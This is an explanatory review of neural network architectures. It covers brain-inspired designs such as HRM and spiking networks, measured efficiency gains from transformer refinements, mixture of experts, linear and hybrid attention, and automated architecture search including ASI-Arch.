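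Engineers have also reached some of the same principles for their own reasons. Zador and colleagues criticise transformers for multiplying by billions of weights at every step, regardless of the input. Engineers designed the mixture of experts to save computation. It avoids much of that work by passing each token through only a few of its many sub-networks.

The cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman reviewed the history in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024) and concluded that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, while ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience. In his view, the problem an engineer faces constrains the choice of algorithm more than the brain does. The prediction-error rule supports this view, since any system that learns from delayed rewards needs some way to credit earlier events. Murray similarly argues that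 engineers usually solve a hard problem first, and neuroscientists then use the solution to form ideas about the brain.

Gershman's argument is weaker when many algorithms could solve the same problem. A transformer and a child can both learn English, but the transformer needs thousands of times as much text. Since either method works, knowing how the child learns could still save engineers a long search. Despite its title, the essay in The Transmitter also predicts that AI will keep borrowing new insights from neuroscience. It argues that intelligence doesn't require a brain's methods, and the transformer is good evidence for that.

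In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), the neuroscientist Renato Duarte used citations to trace what passes between the two fields. He found that the connection is real and growing but narrow. Much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts, while neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI. Two commentaries listed in The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* reply that citations may miss ideas carried by people who moved between the fields, and that many design choices in current AI parallel supposed properties of the brain. The first point is a good one, because a researcher trained in neuroscience may use an idea for years without citing its source. Parallels are much weaker evidence of borrowing, as replay and prediction errors show.

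The magazine also interviewed David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, about what each field could still gain from the other. The introduction to *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still have insights to offer AI in the long term. History can't settle whether that is right, but recent experiments can test it more directly if researchers compare the brain-inspired part with an ordinary one and keep everything else the same.

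### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) attracted a lot of attention in 2025 because it was tiny and did well on puzzles that many large language models could not solve. Its developers at the company Sapient Intelligence drew inspiration from loops between the frontal and parietal regions of the brain, which they described as working at several speeds. The model has two recurrent modules, a fast one that works on details and a slow one that keeps track of the broader plan. The fast module updates several times, then the slow module updates once using the result, and the cycle repeats.

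HRM has 27 million weights and was trained on about 1,000 examples per task. It scored 40% on the public version of ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured 32% on puzzles it had kept hidden, which was still remarkable for such a small model.

The foundation then tested which part was responsible. It replaced only the two modules with an ordinary transformer of about the same size. The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM, though nobody had tuned it for the task. HRM's outer loop mattered far more. It repeatedly feeds the model's answer back in to be improved, and training corrects the model after each round. The foundation also found that most of the performance came from training on the test puzzles' own demonstration pairs. Training on those pairs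 alone lowered the score only from 41% to 31%.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, went further in October 2025 with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). She dropped the biological explanation and used a single network of two layers and 7 million weights, which alternates between updating its working notes and its current answer. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and solved 87% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, compared with 55% for HRM.

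Her Sudoku experiments help explain the difference. Giving TRM two separate networks, as in HRM, lowered its score from 87% to 82%. Restoring HRM's training shortcut instead, which calculates corrections through only the last part of the loop, lowered it to 57%. At this scale, the two brain-inspired modules were unnecessary and probably slightly harmful. Repeated refinement was valuable, but designers can arrive at that idea without studying the brain.

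### HRM-Text

Sapient Intelligence has since tried the design on language. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 billion weights on 40 billion different tokens, some repeated. Training took 46 hours on 16 chips and cost about $1,500. On several benchmarks, the model performed about as well as open models with 2 to 7 billion weights, whose training had used 96 to 432 times as much compute.

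Each of its two modules is a transformer. For every prediction, the model runs the fast module three times and the slow one once, then repeats the cycle. Such deep loops easily become unstable, so Wang and colleagues added a step that rescales the numbers at the end of each module. They also calculated corrections through only the last two module updates at first, then gradually extended this to five. They note that this schedule is consistent with the way reward signals in the brain move to earlier cues.

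HRM-Text's training data was far more unusual than its architecture. Most language models are first trained on enormous amounts of ordinary text, but HRM-Text was trained only on instructions paired with responses, including mathematics problems, textbook exercises and questions about rewritten Wikipedia articles. It learned to predict only the responses, and it could use the whole instruction to process each word in it, rather than just the words up to that point.

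Wang and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on the same data with the same compute, so we can separate these changes. The table shows their average scores across eight benchmarks.

| Training setup | Transformer | HRM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict instructions and responses | 41.9 | 51.5 | 9.6 |
| Predict responses only | 57.6 | 62.3 | 4.7 |
| Predict responses only, with the whole instruction visible | 65.3 | 73.4 | 8.1 |

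Changing the architecture added 5 to 10 points, while changing the training setup added 22 or 23. Some of the gain from the new training setup may come from learning to answer in the expected form. Under the first setup, the transformer scored 40% on a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, which is worse than guessing.

The ordinary transformer in the bottom row also undermines the headline comparison with other companies' models. It averages 65.3, compared with 59.2 for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, which took about 160 times as much compute to train. Since an ordinary transformer also has this advantage, most of the apparent efficiency must come from the data and the training setup.

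Even the setup rows don't measure how much the choice of data contributed, since every model in the table used the same collection. It includes FLAN, a set of tasks with training questions from several of the benchmarks. Larger models also wrote some of the other material, and the compute figures leave out the compute used to train those models. Wang and colleagues checked for test questions that had leaked into the training data and found only a small possible benefit, on a reading test called DROP. But a model can gain a lot from practising the same kinds of question without seeing the test.

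The remaining 5 to 10 points are still interesting because they come from a comparison at equal compute, but it is harder to say how much of that gain comes from separating fast and slow processing, as the brain does. On DROP, HRM scored 82.2, while a transformer with 3 billion weights, trained with about the same compute, scored 77.0. A looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times, scored 76.2, but another looped design, RINS, scored 79.9. Some of HRM's advantage over the ordinary transformers may therefore come from repeating layers in a suitable way.

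Wang and colleagues also tested a language version of TRM, whose fast and slow steps share one set of weights. With 1 billion weights, it was unstable and did much worse than HRM, but it had fewer repetitions than HRM. With 600 million weights and the same number of repetitions as HRM, it scored 78.5 on school mathematics problems against HRM's 78.4, but used about twice as much compute. This reverses Jolicoeur-Martineau's result on Sudoku, so separate modules may help with language. However, both models update one state more often than the other, so the comparison tests whether the modules should share weights, not whether different speeds help. A better test of that brain-inspired idea would keep two separate modules and update them equally often.

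Nobody yet knows whether the gain lasts at larger scale. Wang and colleagues tested HRM at only two sizes, the larger with 1 billion weights, which is too few for a useful scaling law. The model also needs more computation to run than an ordinary transformer with the same number of weights, because each token passes through the modules repeatedly.

### More complicated neurons

Both HRM and the transformer use very simple units. A cortical neuron has branching dendrites that process groups of inputs separately, and its internal state changes at several speeds. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the historian of science Matthew Cobb says of artificial networks that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". Evolution produced elaborate neurons despite the resources they require, so AI designers may be wrong to use simple ones.

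Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, tested this with artificial neurons whose complexity they could adjust. Each neuron adds up its inputs in groups, as dendrites do, and passes the totals through a small network of its own. The result updates a set of memory units that fade at different rates, and the neuron combines these into a single output. If a layer has N neurons, each with k_e weights for internal processing and k_c for its connections, the total budget is

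P = N(k_e + k_c)

so making each neuron more complicated leaves fewer neurons.

Spieler and colleagues trained these networks to add two spoken digits and to predict the next character of Wikipedia text. The networks did better with more neurons, and also with more complicated ones. With a fixed budget, the best networks had neurons of intermediate complexity. When the researchers quadrupled the budget for the text task, the best network had both more neurons (1,024 instead of 512) and more complicated ones (25 memory units each instead of 15).

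Their explanation treats each neuron as a noisy channel. A layer carries roughly

I = ½ Σ log₂(1 + s·i^(−β))

bits of useful information, where the sum runs over neurons i = 1 to N. The signal-to-noise ratio s rises as neurons become more complicated, and β measures how much the neurons repeat one another. If s is 3, the first neuron carries one bit. Raising s to 15 adds only one more bit, so investing everything in complexity soon brings poor returns. Adding neurons also brings diminishing returns. With s at 3 and β at 1, the fourth neuron carries only 0.4 bits. A mixture of both investments does best, and more connections help by allowing the neurons to carry more distinct signals. With four fitted numbers, this formula reproduced the shape of the results on text quite well.

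This is a cleaner experiment than HRM, because Spieler and colleagues varied the brain-inspired feature directly. Within their design, complexity caused the gain, and the pattern held as the number of weights grew about a thousandfold. But they mainly compared versions of the same recurrent network, so the results show how to divide a budget within that design, not whether it would beat a good transformer. They also saw a similar trade-off between the number and size of attention heads in transformers, which suggests that the principle may have little to do with neurons in particular. Networks with the same number of weights can take very different amounts of time on current chips, but intermediate complexity was still best when the budget was time or arithmetic operations.

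### Spikes

Spiking networks copy the way neurons stay silent most of the time and send brief pulses. A suitable chip, such as Intel's Loihi 2, therefore has to do work only when a pulse arrives. Zador and colleagues expect large energy savings, but say that wider use will need algorithms designed for spikes from the start, rather than ordinary models pruned afterwards.

SpikingBrain, which a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented in 2025, shows why the savings are hard to attribute. Its smaller version has 7 billion weights. The team started with the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, an ordinary transformer, and continued training on about 150 billion tokens. They replaced full attention with kinds that need less computation, including linear attention, for which computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. They also converted the activity passing between layers into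 spikes, about 69% of which were zero.

The model began answering a prompt of 4 million tokens more than 100 times as fast as the original. The speedup comes from a form of attention that needs less computation and works without spikes. The spikes could save energy on specialised chips, but they did not make the model more capable, and it scored somewhat below Qwen2.5 on standard tests. The approach also worked in a larger version with 76 billion weights. However, most of the knowledge in these models came from training an ordinary transformer, so they are poor evidence that a spiking network could learn language more efficiently from scratch.

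## How much has AI gained from changes of architecture?

Engineers have usually changed AI architectures because an existing design was slow, unstable or expensive, not because of anything they had learned about brains. The record of those changes shows how much AI has gained from new architectures so far.

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of language models to estimate the total gain from algorithmic progress. They concluded that the compute needed to reach a given performance fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Their estimate covers everything except the amount of compute, including architecture, training methods and the balance between model size and data. The models differed in many ways at once, so this method can't separate the effects of individual changes. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that the estimate might be about ten times too high, because compute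 budgets and measured efficiency rose together.

### Taking a modern transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain through experiments. They started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million weights, replaced one part at a time with an alternative, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | What it does | Compute multiplier |
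|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each step instead of after it | Rescales the numbers going into a step, which keeps training stable | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Adapts the size of each weight's updates (a training method) | 1.67 |
| Rotary position codes | Rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Adds a gate to the small network in each layer | 1.17 |
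| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | Simplifies the rescaling | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Change how fast training slows down (a training method) | Under 1.05 |

The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues reverted four parts at once (the position codes, the normalisation, the gate and the schedule) to get something close to the transformer of 2017. If the separate gains had multiplied, this older model would have needed 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. An LSTM should have needed 21.7 times as much, but it needed 7.9 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together. The size of the overlap depends on the method, though. The measured figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from fitted curves, while individual training runs give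 2.7 and 5.9.

### The LSTM and the transformer

A loss of 5.3 is very poor. A model at that level typically gives the right token a probability of about one in 200. To find out whether the gap changes as models improve, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to each. If ℓ is the removable part of the loss, meaning the loss minus 1.9, the curves are

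transformer: ℓ = 86.2·C^(−0.093)

LSTM: ℓ = 39.7·C^(−0.067)

Solving each for the compute C and dividing one by the other gives the transformer's lead at any target:

C_LSTM / C_transformer = k·ℓ^(−4.2)

where k is a constant and 4.2 is the difference between 1/0.067 and 1/0.093. The lead therefore grows as the target gets harder. At a removable loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At 2.5 it needed 29 times as much. Extending the curves to the compute that developers used in 2017 gives a lead of about 77, somewhat above the 60 that Ho and colleagues had estimated for the same change.

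By contrast, the later improvements to the transformer helped about as much at every size tested. The 2017-style model had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093.

At the compute budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of about 3,360-fold. Replacing the LSTM with an early transformer contributed a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and data, which DeepMind's Chinchilla study recommended in 2022, contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else they included contributed 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the change of architecture made up 72% of the total. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 of Ho and colleagues. Better data or many small innovations could explain the difference.

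The yearly rate of progress is hard to interpret because it depends on the baseline. A series of transformers with mixture of experts appears to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because developers train each one with more compute and the lead over the LSTM grows with compute. But the same series has a constant advantage of about twofold over an ordinary transformer. Much of the apparently steady progress may have come from one invention, the transformer of 2017, becoming more valuable as compute budgets grew.

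The 2023 figures depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer had 29 million weights. At the usual six operations per weight per token, its training took around 10^17 operations, about a hundred-thousandth of a large 2023 run. If the curves still matched the measured results at 10^16 operations but the gap between their exponents were up to 25% larger or smaller, the total gain would range from 485 to 35,860. Earlier studies disagree about whether such a gap exists. Some found almost the same exponent for different architectures, but a 2021 study of speech by Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol did find a steeper curve for transformers.

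The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline. It was a plain one-layer model without later improvements, and training passed errors back through only 32 tokens at a time. Gundlach and colleagues did tune the learning rate for both designs, and a two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version. But engineers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs, so better LSTM settings may exist. On the other hand, the training texts were only 128 tokens long, which gave the transformer little chance to benefit from its direct access to distant words. The experiments are good evidence that the transformer learns more from the same compute, but much weaker evidence that its advantage reached a factor of hundreds.

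### Mixture of experts

Since 2017, engineers have changed both main parts of the transformer's layer. Mixture of experts changes the small network that processes each position separately. It replaces that network with many alternatives, called experts, and adds a router that scores every expert for each token. Only the experts with the highest scores run. If x is the token's vector, the layer's output is

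y = Σ g_i(x)·E_i(x)

where the sum covers the chosen experts, E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and g_i(x) is its weight, which the router sets. The model can therefore store far more than it uses on any one token. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot with 2.8 trillion weights, of which each token uses 104 billion. The router picks 16 experts out of 896.

The router can easily send most tokens to a few experts, so that the others learn little and their chips sit idle. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes a remedy that adds a correction to each expert's score and adjusts it after every training step according to how busy that expert was. The corrections affect which experts run, but not how much weight their outputs receive.

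Gundlach and colleagues used other people's comparisons, rather than their own tests, to estimate that mixture of experts gives a training gain of at most about twofold. They chose that limit because the studies that held compute equal found gains either slightly or far below it. Developers may have found better ways to scale the number of experts since then. A model with many experts also takes less compute to run than an ordinary transformer with the same total number of weights, but it needs enough memory to hold all its weights.

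### Linear attention

Full attention keeps the key and value of every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. Linear attention avoids this by leaving out the softmax step. Without softmax, a position with query q receives the sum of v_i(k_i·q) over all earlier tokens i, which is the same as (Σ v_i k_iᵀ)q. The program can therefore add each new product to a single matrix S and discard the key and value:

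S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ

To read the memory, it multiplies S_t by the query. The matrix stays the same size however long the text becomes.

This version can only add. Suppose a story mentions that Anna lives in Oslo, and later that she has moved to Rome. If both sentences use the same key for Anna's home, a query with that key retrieves the sum of "Oslo" and "Rome". Newer designs correct the memory instead, by a method called the delta rule. The program looks up what the memory currently returns for the key, subtracts that from the new value, and writes only the difference:

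S_t = S_(t−1) + β_t(v_t − S_(t−1)k_t)k_tᵀ

The number β_t sets the strength of the correction. If the key has length one and β_t is 1, "Rome" replaces "Oslo" completely. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) traces β_t to work by Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff in 1960. The rule has the same form as the prediction-error rule in reinforcement learning, since both move a stored estimate partway towards a new observation.

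Gated DeltaNet, a widely used version, also multiplies the old memory by a number between 0 and 1 at each step, so that outdated information fades. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), its memory in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 is a 128-by-128 matrix. Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention gives each dimension of the key its own rate of fading, so the model can keep some kinds of information while it forgets others (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026). *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that this change alone lowered the loss by about 0.02 in models of 5 to 15 billion weights and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points.

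These are gains over other kinds of linear attention. Compared with full attention, linear attention is mostly a way to reduce the compute needed to run models. *Mixture of Layers with Hybrid Attention* (2026) reports small tests in which DeltaNet's clear lead over full attention vanished as the models became wider. DeltaNet's perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better) was 2.79 lower when the vectors had 128 numbers, 1.12 lower at 512, and 0.10 higher at 1,024. DeltaNet seems to help most when a model is too narrow for full attention to work well.

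### Hybrids

A hybrid combines the two kinds of layer, usually three linear layers to one of full attention, because they are good at different things. Full attention can retrieve an exact word from far back, which a linear layer's fixed-size memory may have lost. Linear layers, which are recurrent, can track something that changes, such as which cup hides the ball after a series of swaps. This is hard for a transformer because each step depends on the one before. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) gives the same explanation for combining them.

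The best test so far comes from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two models with about 7 billion weights each, trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. One was the institute's existing transformer, Olmo 3. The other had Gated DeltaNet in place of three-quarters of the attention layers and was otherwise nearly identical.

They also doubled the correction strength, which lets writing reverse the sign of what a key has stored. In ordinary Gated DeltaNet, writing can shrink the stored part but can't reverse its sign. Doubling the strength means that, apart from the fading, the stored part is multiplied by 1 − 2β_t, which can approach −1. A layer can then record whether someone has flipped a switch an odd or even number of times by reversing the sign with each flip. Merrill and colleagues also proved that hybrids can solve some problems related to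 running code that neither kind of layer can solve alone.

The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and therefore 35% less compute, a compute multiplier of about 1.5. It matched Olmo 3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens, a multiplier of nearly 2. At the end of the main training, it was ahead on mathematics (27.0 to 23.3) but behind on code (17.1 to 19.6).

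Later training removed the hybrid's deficit on code, but that comparison was less controlled because the hybrid's second stage of training used a different selection of data and larger batches. Its best result on long texts has the same problem. On RULER, which tests finding and using information in long texts, the hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens, against 70.9 for Olmo 3. It scored 76.9 when it was extended to long texts by the same method as Olmo 3, so more than half of the gain came from a new extension method.

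Smaller experiments, with models of up to about a billion weights, gave a similar answer. Merrill and colleagues fitted the curve

L(N, D) = E + A/N^0.22 + B/D^0.22

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The coefficient B was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid, a difference too large to be chance. Since (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) is about 1.8, this implies that the hybrid needs little more than half as much data to bring the last term of the formula down to a given level. When they let the exponents vary, the two designs' exponents were statistically indistinguishable. The hybrid's advantage looks like the transformer's later refinements, which shifted the curve without making it steeper, and unlike the reported advantage of the transformer over the LSTM. They projected that the data savings would grow from 1.3-fold at 1 billion weights to 1.9-fold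 at 70 billion, but the largest of those models is far beyond the sizes they fitted.

Also, in three-quarters of Olmo 3's layers, each position could draw on only the latest 4,096 tokens. Merrill and colleagues replaced those layers, so a comparison with a transformer that has full attention in every layer might give a different result.

The saving in memory is much larger than the gain in learning. For a text of about 32,000 tokens, an ordinary attention layer of this size needs 512 megabytes to store its keys and values. Sharing them among several attention heads, as most models now do, reduces that to 128 megabytes, and also limiting attention to 4,096 tokens reduces it to 16 megabytes. The Gated DeltaNet layer needs about 1 megabyte for a text of any length.

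### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times. Eight layers that run four times do about as much arithmetic per token as 32 separate layers, but have only a quarter as many weights. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues described an early version, the Universal Transformer, in 2018. A looped model can also run its block more times on harder problems, which a fixed stack of layers cannot do.

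Looping doesn't reduce the arithmetic needed for a given depth, so any gain in training efficiency has to come from better learning. Looping could plausibly improve learning because many problems require repeating the same step, which a looped model has to learn only once. In the HRM-Text experiments on reading, a plain looped transformer did slightly worse than an ordinary one, while RINS, which repeats only its early layers, did about three points better. A gain of that size on one test can't be converted into a compute multiplier, and the models were small.

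### Adding up the gains since 2017

Published improvements in architecture since the first transformer have together been equivalent to roughly a 4- to 8-fold increase in compute. This estimate multiplies the gains from the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested together (1.33-fold or 2.7-fold, depending on the method), mixture of experts (up to 2-fold) and hybrid layers (about 1.5-fold). The compute that developers used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so nine years of architectural changes were equivalent to roughly 12 to 18 months of growth in compute.

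That figure could be too high, because the gains probably overlap. It could also be too low, because it leaves out unpublished designs and any change whose value grows with scale. It covers only learning during training, though designers have often changed architectures mainly to make models cheaper to run.

### What the leading open models use

By March 2026, hybrids were spreading quickly. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* lists hybrids from Alibaba, Moonshot, Nvidia and IBM. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call hybrids a mainstream choice in *ArchSpace*, a proposal for testing new designs in public. Raschka (2026) reports in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* that the Korean company Upstage used the same three-to-one pattern in Solar Open 2.

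| Model | Total weights | Weights used per token | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 69 linear layers, 24 full |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion, plus a 196-billion-weight lookup memory | 8 billion when reading, 16 billion when writing | Nearby tokens in all 40 layers, selected distant text in 38 |
| Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | 15 billion | Three linear layers to one full |
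| AliceAI Foundation | 80 billion | 3 billion | Three linear layers to one full |

All four use mixture of experts, but DeepSeek has not adopted linear attention. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company kept the transformer and made several upgrades. The model's attention layers compress earlier text into fewer entries, score those entries with little computation, and attend only to the highest-scoring ones. In V4.1-Flash, several layers also share the same stored entries. The main store takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what the previous version needed and 1/437 of what DeepSeek's first model needed. When the text grows from 4,000 tokens to a million, the arithmetic for each new token rises by only a quarter. DeepSeek has therefore achieved much of the efficiency expected of linear attention while keeping a form of attention that can look up particular passages.

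Moonshot has moved in the same direction. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that the November 2026 version, K3.1 Pro, kept all 69 linear layers but changed the other 24 so that each position attends to at most 2,048 earlier ones. He describes most of K3's new parts as efficiency measures. The exception is how layers pass on their results. An ordinary transformer adds every layer's output to a running total, while K3 uses attention to decide how much each earlier contribution should count. This lowers the loss slightly and adds about 4% to the cost of training.

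Moonshot says K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. That gain includes the effects of better data and training methods, so the new architecture's share could be much smaller. DeepSeek's comparisons don't isolate the effect of architecture either. V4.1-Flash has a third as many weights as V4-Pro and performs about as well before the final stages of training, but DeepSeek attributes part of this to better data.

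Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* recounts that the Chinese company MiniMax found linear attention weak on reasoning and long conversations, and went back to full attention for its M2 model. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts 138 models, of which 96 use attention in which several heads share keys and values. Some of the 96 are hybrids rather than ordinary transformers.

The closed laboratories publish much less. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of its architecture beyond calling it a transformer, and outsiders know little about the newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Moonshot acknowledges that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders cannot tell whether a better architecture contributes to that lead or whether it comes only from more compute, better data and better training.

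### Why has the transformer lasted?

The transformer has dominated the field for nine years. It may be close to the best possible architecture, or it may simply suit the chips, software and habits that engineers already have. The computer scientist Sara Hooker called the second possibility the "hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay, which argued that an idea can beat better ones because it fits the available machines. A lack of suitable hardware once held back neural networks themselves. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to detect cats, and a year later another group did similar work with a few graphics chips.

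The transformer's parallel design suits those chips, but this can't directly explain its lead over the LSTM in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues. They counted arithmetic operations rather than hours, so time that chips spent idle didn't count against the LSTM. Hardware may still have helped indirectly. Engineers can run fewer experiments on a design that trains slowly, so they learn less about how to tune it. For example, researchers long believed that plain gradient descent was much worse than Adam for transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

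The return of recurrence also fits Hooker's account. An LSTM passes its old state through a nonlinear function at every step, so the steps have to run in order. Linear attention changes its memory only by multiplying and adding, S → SM + N, where M and N depend on the new token. Two such steps in a row give

(SM₁ + N₁)M₂ + N₂ = S(M₁M₂) + (N₁M₂ + N₂)

which has the same form as a single step. A chip can therefore combine many steps in parallel before it knows the starting state. Recurrence returned to large language models in a form that suits the chips, and nobody knows how well less convenient forms would do with the same effort.

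Software creates another obstacle. When many requests begin with the same text, a program can save the keys and values for that text and reuse them. A linear layer has only one matrix, so the program must save a copy before later words change it. Kimi (2026) had to contribute new code to a widely used program for running language models before others could do this with K3. Automated searches can also favour designs that suit existing software. Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, rejected any design whose training steps took at least 1.2 times as long as the existing design's.

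Attention succeeds partly because its memory grows with the text, an advantage that doesn't depend on chips. A matrix of 128 by 128 numbers can hold at most 128 independent associations without interference, so a memory of fixed size must eventually lose details that a growing one could keep. This is a good reason to include something like attention in any system that must recall long texts exactly, but it doesn't show that the rest of the transformer is close to the best design.

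The alternatives that engineers have tested at scale also closely resemble the transformer. Hybrids and mixtures of experts keep its stack of layers and the running total to which each layer adds its output, and developers train them in much the same way. If none of them beats the transformer by much, it may be a local optimum, as the brain may be, and better architectures may exist among less similar designs.

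Better comparisons could separate these explanations. Researchers would need to tune a rival design as much as the transformer has been tuned, at several sizes, and record both the operations and the time each takes to reach the same loss. If the rival needed fewer operations but more time, the hardware lottery would explain its disadvantage. If it needed more of both, and further tuning stopped helping, that would be evidence that the transformer is better than that particular rival. Olmo Hybrid needed fewer operations than the transformer and trained about as fast, so the pure transformer was not the best design even for today's chips.

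Another test would be to compare architectures on chips with different strengths from today's, such as chips that keep memory and arithmetic in the same place. If the ranking changed, that would show that today's ranking partly reflects the hardware. A design that also needed fewer operations than the transformer would be better in a stronger sense, because its advantage would not depend on the machine.

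## What do AI systems find when they search for new architectures?

Engineers have tried few designs that differ much from the transformer, partly because a single new design can take a specialist months. Programs can propose, train and test designs much faster, so automated architecture search may be the best way to find less familiar ones. So far, these searches have found small improvements within families of designs that people had already invented.

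### Searches before 2025

In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google used one neural network to design others. Their "controller" was a recurrent network that wrote the description of an image classifier one choice at a time. For each layer it picked a filter height and width (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels each), the number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64), and which earlier layers to connect to. The program then trained the classifier, measured its accuracy R on held-out pictures, and moved the controller's weights in the direction

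(R − b)·∇ log P(a)

where P(a) is the probability the controller had given to its choices and b is the average accuracy of recent designs. Choices that led to better-than-average classifiers became more likely. After 12,800 classifiers and with the help of 800 graphics chips, the best design had an error of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. That was about as good as the best human designs of the time.

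With 64 filter options per layer, there are about 10^27 possible 15-layer networks, all of them convolutional. People had defined this search space, the set of designs the controller could reach, by hand. It did not include attention, so the controller could not have found attention however long it ran.

In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar picked designs at random from the same search spaces that leading search methods used. Random search did at least as well as ENAS, one of the best-known methods, and a version that shared trained weights among candidates beat every published search method on a language modelling test. This is probably because experts had filled the spaces with good designs, so almost any choice was decent and much of the credit for the results belonged to those experts.

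Later searches started from the transformer. In the same year David So, Chen Liang and Le found the Evolved Transformer by repeatedly altering good designs and keeping the better variants. It matched the translation quality of the large original transformer with 37.6% fewer weights. At 7 million weights it beat the original by 0.7 BLEU, but its lead was smaller in large models. In 2021 So and colleagues found Primer with a search that could rearrange lower-level operations. Primer's two main changes were squaring the output of a standard function in each layer's small network and adding a short convolution after the steps that compute queries, keys and values.

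Primer's developers reported that it needed about a quarter of the training compute of an older transformer at 500 million weights. That would be a bigger gain than Gundlach and colleagues found for all the transformer refinements they tested combined, so much of it may come from the choice of baseline. Both changes are useful, although Primer is still a transformer. Nvidia has used the squared function in its Nemotron models, and Gated DeltaNet has similar short convolutions.

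In 2020, Esteban Real and colleagues at Google tried to do without a hand-designed search space. They started from empty programs and used an evolutionary search to fill them with basic mathematical operations. On very small image-classification tasks, the search rediscovered neural networks trained by backpropagation, along with a few known refinements. This was impressive for a search with no machine learning concepts built in, but so few random programs do anything useful that it used its computing power to reach ideas people already had.

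### ASI-Arch

Language models offer a middle way, because they can write any program but already know which kinds of program tend to work. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, describe a system called ASI-Arch that used this to look for better forms of linear attention. It started from DeltaNet and repeated four steps:

1. The system picks one of the ten best designs so far as a parent. It shows a language model this parent, four other good designs, and relevant entries from a library based on about 100 human papers.
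2. The model writes code for a new design and explains the idea behind it. Other models reject the proposal if it is too similar to an earlier one or has an obvious fault, such as letting the network see later words.
3. The system trains the design and tests it. A debugging agent repairs crashes, and a monitor stops any run that is less than half as fast as DeltaNet's.
4. Another model compares the result with those of related designs and records the lessons for later rounds.

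Each design's score was the average of three parts, based on its improvement in loss, its improvement on standard tests, and a language model's rating of its novelty, elegance and efficiency. The first two parts levelled off as the improvements grew, so the rating had more influence late in the search.

The search took about 10,000 GPU hours (a GPU hour is one chip used for one hour), and further testing brought the total to about 20,000.

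| Stage | Weights | Training tokens | Designs tested | Designs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 | 1,350 |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | About 150 | 105 |
| Final comparison | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 | – |

Xu and colleagues call the 105 designs state of the art because they beat DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet at the verification stage. This was a fairly low standard. One design's loss was only 0.0075 lower than Gated DeltaNet's, and another's average test score was only 0.27 points higher.

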